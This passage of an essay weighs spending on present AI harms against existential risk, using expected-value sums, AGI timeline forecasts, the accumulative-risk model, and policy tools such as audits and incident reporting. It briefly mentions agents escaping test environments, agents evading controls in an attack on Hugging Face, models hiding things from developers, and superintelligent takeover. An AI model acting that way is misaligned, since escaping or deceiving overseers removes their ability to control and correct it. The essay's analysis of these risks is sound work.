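The comparison doesn't specify what should count as a flight. A limit of one in ten million for each new model is a different standard from one in ten million for the century. Price's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, though, because many experts put the risk far above any such limit. He makes a strong argument for studying the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish how much to spend or whether a particular research programme would make anyone safer. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited, and recommends that people working on short-term and long-term risks work together.

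### A comparison with invented numbers

One way to decide how much to spend is to calculate expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent 1,000 of the 100,000 deaths that a harm will otherwise cause. The second would slightly lower the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive.

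| Programme | Effect | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | Prevents 1% of 100,000 deaths | 1,000 |
| Extinction, low estimate | Lowers the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in ten million | 800 |
| Extinction, high estimate | Lowers the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in a million | 8,000 |

The two programmes have equal expected value if the second lowers the chance of extinction by one in eight million. The foundation could not learn from any observation whether its programme lowers the chance by more or less than that.

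The foundation could try to work out the figure from two others, the probability of the catastrophe without the programme, c, and the share of that risk which the programme removes, f:

reduction in the chance of extinction = c × f

Suppose the programme removes one part in 100,000 of the risk. If the risk is 1%, the reduction is one in ten million, and addressing the present harm is the better choice. If the risk is 10%, the reduction is one in a million, and the extinction programme is much the better choice. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century at one in ten (cited in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022). Someone who accepts his estimate and someone who thinks the risk is ten times smaller would therefore fund different programmes. The share f is even harder to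 estimate, since nobody has measured how much a piece of research reduced the risk of extinction.

Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't help much. Suppose the foundation considers three reductions in extinction risk equally likely: one in a billion, one in ten million and one in 100,000. These would avert 8, 800 and 80,000 expected deaths, an average of about 26,900. The present harm should come first on two of the three estimates, but the extinction programme ranks far ahead if the foundation uses the average, almost entirely because of the most optimistic guess.

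### Objections to such sums

Loi and colleagues object to longtermism on the grounds that such probabilities are only personal judgements, and their objection applies here too. Price thinks they differ from measured probabilities only in degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to go on either, and people who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. He is right that we can't avoid the judgement. But the engineers had designed the booster and knew how cold the night would be, while people who estimate the risk of extinction from AI are judging systems that don't exist yet. Their estimates deserve less trust, and there is little evidence to support a decision that changes when c goes from 1% to 10%.

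Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else, anybody can claim our money by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but even if the chance of extinction is 10%, a grant might change it by only one in a billion.

Supporters can reply that small contributions add up. If 10,000 programmes each removed one part in 100,000 of the risk, together they would remove a tenth of it. Similarly, people have reason to vote even though a single vote almost never decides an election. But the contributions won't add up if most of the programmes study the same thing or something that turns out not to matter.

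The comparison also counts only deaths, so it leaves out the victims of fake nude pictures and biased hiring software. One could assign a number to each of these harms, but Loi and colleagues deny that benefits elsewhere can outweigh a violation of basic rights. Being killed also violates someone's rights, though, so respect for rights doesn't by itself favour the present. Still, failing to make a small reduction in a risk is different from tolerating a wrong that one has the power to stop. Governments in particular have duties to their citizens that they can't drop just because the money would achieve more elsewhere.

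Loi and colleagues also suspect that such methods neglect dangers with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with a threat to its existence. They say empirical research is needed to show how common this bias is. Expected-value reasoning can accommodate at least part of this objection, because a calculation that included the chain would give a higher value to protecting rights.

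### How far experts disagree about timing

How soon very capable AI might arrive affects which work is useful. A fifteen-year research programme would come too late for a danger that arrives in two years, while emergency measures make less sense if the danger is decades away. Forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, of when most members of an expert panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the survey's demanding definition, a commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.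 The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave a median of 2047.

That forecast is conditional. When the 80% is taken into account, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

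In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. AI Impacts defined the first as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, and the second as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. These definitions are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-known weaknesses of expert surveys and warns that the people surveyed may be unusually optimistic about their field. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

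The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts earlier and narrower milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

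| Forecast | What has to happen | Median or main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace a company's human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI can replace a company's software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
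| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Some of these forecasts could be compatible, since an AI company might automate its own research long before anyone automated law or accountancy. But the AI Futures Project expects automated research to speed up everything that follows, while the experts who answered 2050 evidently expect a slower process.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The forecast date then moved earlier in April, slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted "huge weaknesses" in their original method, which extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete.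 It isn't clear how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's engineers, or whether any length would be enough.

The November change followed a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

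Forecasters who expect slower progress may also have reason to reconsider. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, slightly below their forecast with more than seven months of the year left. If the trend continued, the forecast would prove too cautious, though one benchmark is weak evidence of when AI could do every office job.

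Where researchers work may also influence these opinions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but researchers at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The academics may know less about unreleased models, or the company researchers may be influenced by their employers' enthusiasm. The sample is too small to show which.

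None of these forecasts is an estimate of danger. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and remain under control, and a much weaker system could help someone start a war before then. The spread of dates is a reason to avoid a plan that works only if one of them is right. Mowshowitz criticises both plans that assume there is time to spare and plans that fail if the decisive events don't happen in 2027.

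### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers think that choosing between present and future risks is a mistake because present risks can lead to future ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, since it might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons. The same could be true of current AI. If countries believe they are in an AI arms race, they may cut corners on safety and find it harder to cooperate on other dangers, including ones unrelated to AI.

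A harm can matter in this way even if its effect is small. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this decade is 2%, and faked videos and false reports raise it to 2.2%. Preventing them would reduce the chance of nuclear war by 0.2 percentage points and also protect people from fraud and humiliation. These numbers are invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't offer real ones. They argue that such pathways are plausible without superintelligence, but not that they are likely.

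*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

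Atoosa Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have coped, but here the blackout crashes markets that were already unstable, and people who no longer trust any source of information turn on one another. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

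A simple sum shows how weakened systems can turn a small shock into a large one. Suppose that each failure causes k further failures on average. The total from one initial failure is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. If k is 0.5, one failure leads to two in all. At 0.9 the total is 10, at 0.99 it is 100, and at 1 or above the sum has no limit. A harm that only raises k from 0.9 to 0.99 might look unimportant until the next shock, when ten times as much breaks.

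An obvious objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but most countries recovered within a few years, so it is a poor example of an irreversible collapse. She explains how things could get very bad more convincingly than why they would stay that way.

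Critics may also say that the model is too complicated to predict anything. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it reflects how the world works and gives us reason to monitor how harms interact. That monitoring would need a way to recognise when society is close to collapse, but she leaves the choice of thresholds to later work. Without thresholds, almost any social problem could count as a step towards extinction, and the model wouldn't help anyone choose between two problems.

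The accumulative view corrects the common assumption that present-day harms are separate from existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns, unlike his own, were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms Gebru studies could contribute to the outcome Hinton fears. But the view gives people who share Hinton's concerns a reason to care about disinformation or insecure infrastructure, and much less reason to care about an unfair loan decision, which is a serious wrong even if it doesn't make extinction more likely.

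In a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, the philosopher Dan Williams said that we need to think about all of AI's impacts all of the time, because they affect one another. Mounk compared this to people in 1800, who would have been right to worry both about the misery of industrial cities and about how industry would change warfare. This is sensible advice for scholars, but it is less useful to a regulator with ten inspectors, who has to choose what to inspect.

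### Measures that serve both

Such a regulator would do better to look for rules that help with both kinds of risk, such as requirements for independent audits. To audit a hiring program, an inspector might submit identical CVs under different names and compare the scores. To audit a company's test environment for agents, an inspector would try to break out of it. The audits require different skills, but a single law can give both inspectors what they need: a legal right to examine the system, independence from the company that built it, and the power to demand changes.

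A duty to report incidents would also help with both present and future risks. Many incidents now go unrecorded, and the developer may be the only one who knows that an agent got out of a test environment. Reports of near misses would be particularly useful for work on future risks, because they supply some of the feedback it otherwise lacks. Researchers learned more about how agents evade controls from the attack on Hugging Face than they could have from a thought experiment. But incident reports can't give warning of a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller incidents.

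Liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, works best for ordinary harms, where it compensates the victims and gives the company a financial reason to prevent the next case. The incentive is too weak for a large enough disaster. If a company worth $500 billion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can lose at most 5% of that amount, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Liability could still reduce the larger risk if the carelessness that causes small accidents also causes big ones, because the company would pay for the small ones first. Legislators could strengthen the incentive by requiring insurance, since an insurer would want to inspect the company before covering it.

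Swoboda and colleagues discuss a broader version of this idea, that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as haste, greed and poor foresight. If so, we could reduce existential risk by dealing with those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway, and would hardly need to study superintelligence. They reply that we may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Some dangers might also arise without anyone being reckless, for example when separate teams publish individually harmless results that are dangerous in combination. Shared measures can therefore do a lot for both causes but can't replace specialised work on either.

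### Where the two still compete

Few people can do this work. An engineer who can examine a model's internal representations could spend a month looking for the cause of a racial bias or for signs that the model is hiding something from its developers. Some methods help with both, and Kasirzadeh notes that work on making models interpretable has already moved from social risks to existential ones, but an engineer working on one problem still has less time for the other.

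The choice of where to spend that month should depend less on each cause's total importance than on what one more person would add. The first specialist to test a widely used hiring program may find its worst faults, while the twentieth will probably find little. The same is true of research on controlling superintelligence. So even someone sure that extinction is the greater danger could have good reason to fund work on present harms, if enough people are already studying extinction. Loi and colleagues think the longtermist side has more than its share, and mention $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. Without a comparable total for work on present harms, we can't tell from that figure which side is short of money.

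Dealing with both kinds of risk in one bill takes fewer committee hearings and less of the legislative session than separate bills would, but it unites the opponents of each part. A protection against deepfakes that would have passed by itself may fail along with a disputed rule about catastrophic risk.

The hardest conflict is over who should control powerful AI. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, to protect against decisive risks, and a network of separate bodies to watch for accumulative ones. She thinks governments can combine the two. But central oversight works by limiting who may build the most capable models, and the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed worried most often about the concentration of power and about rapid progress out of public view. If only three companies had a licence to develop such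 models, a government could watch them more easily, but everyone else would depend on those companies and that government.
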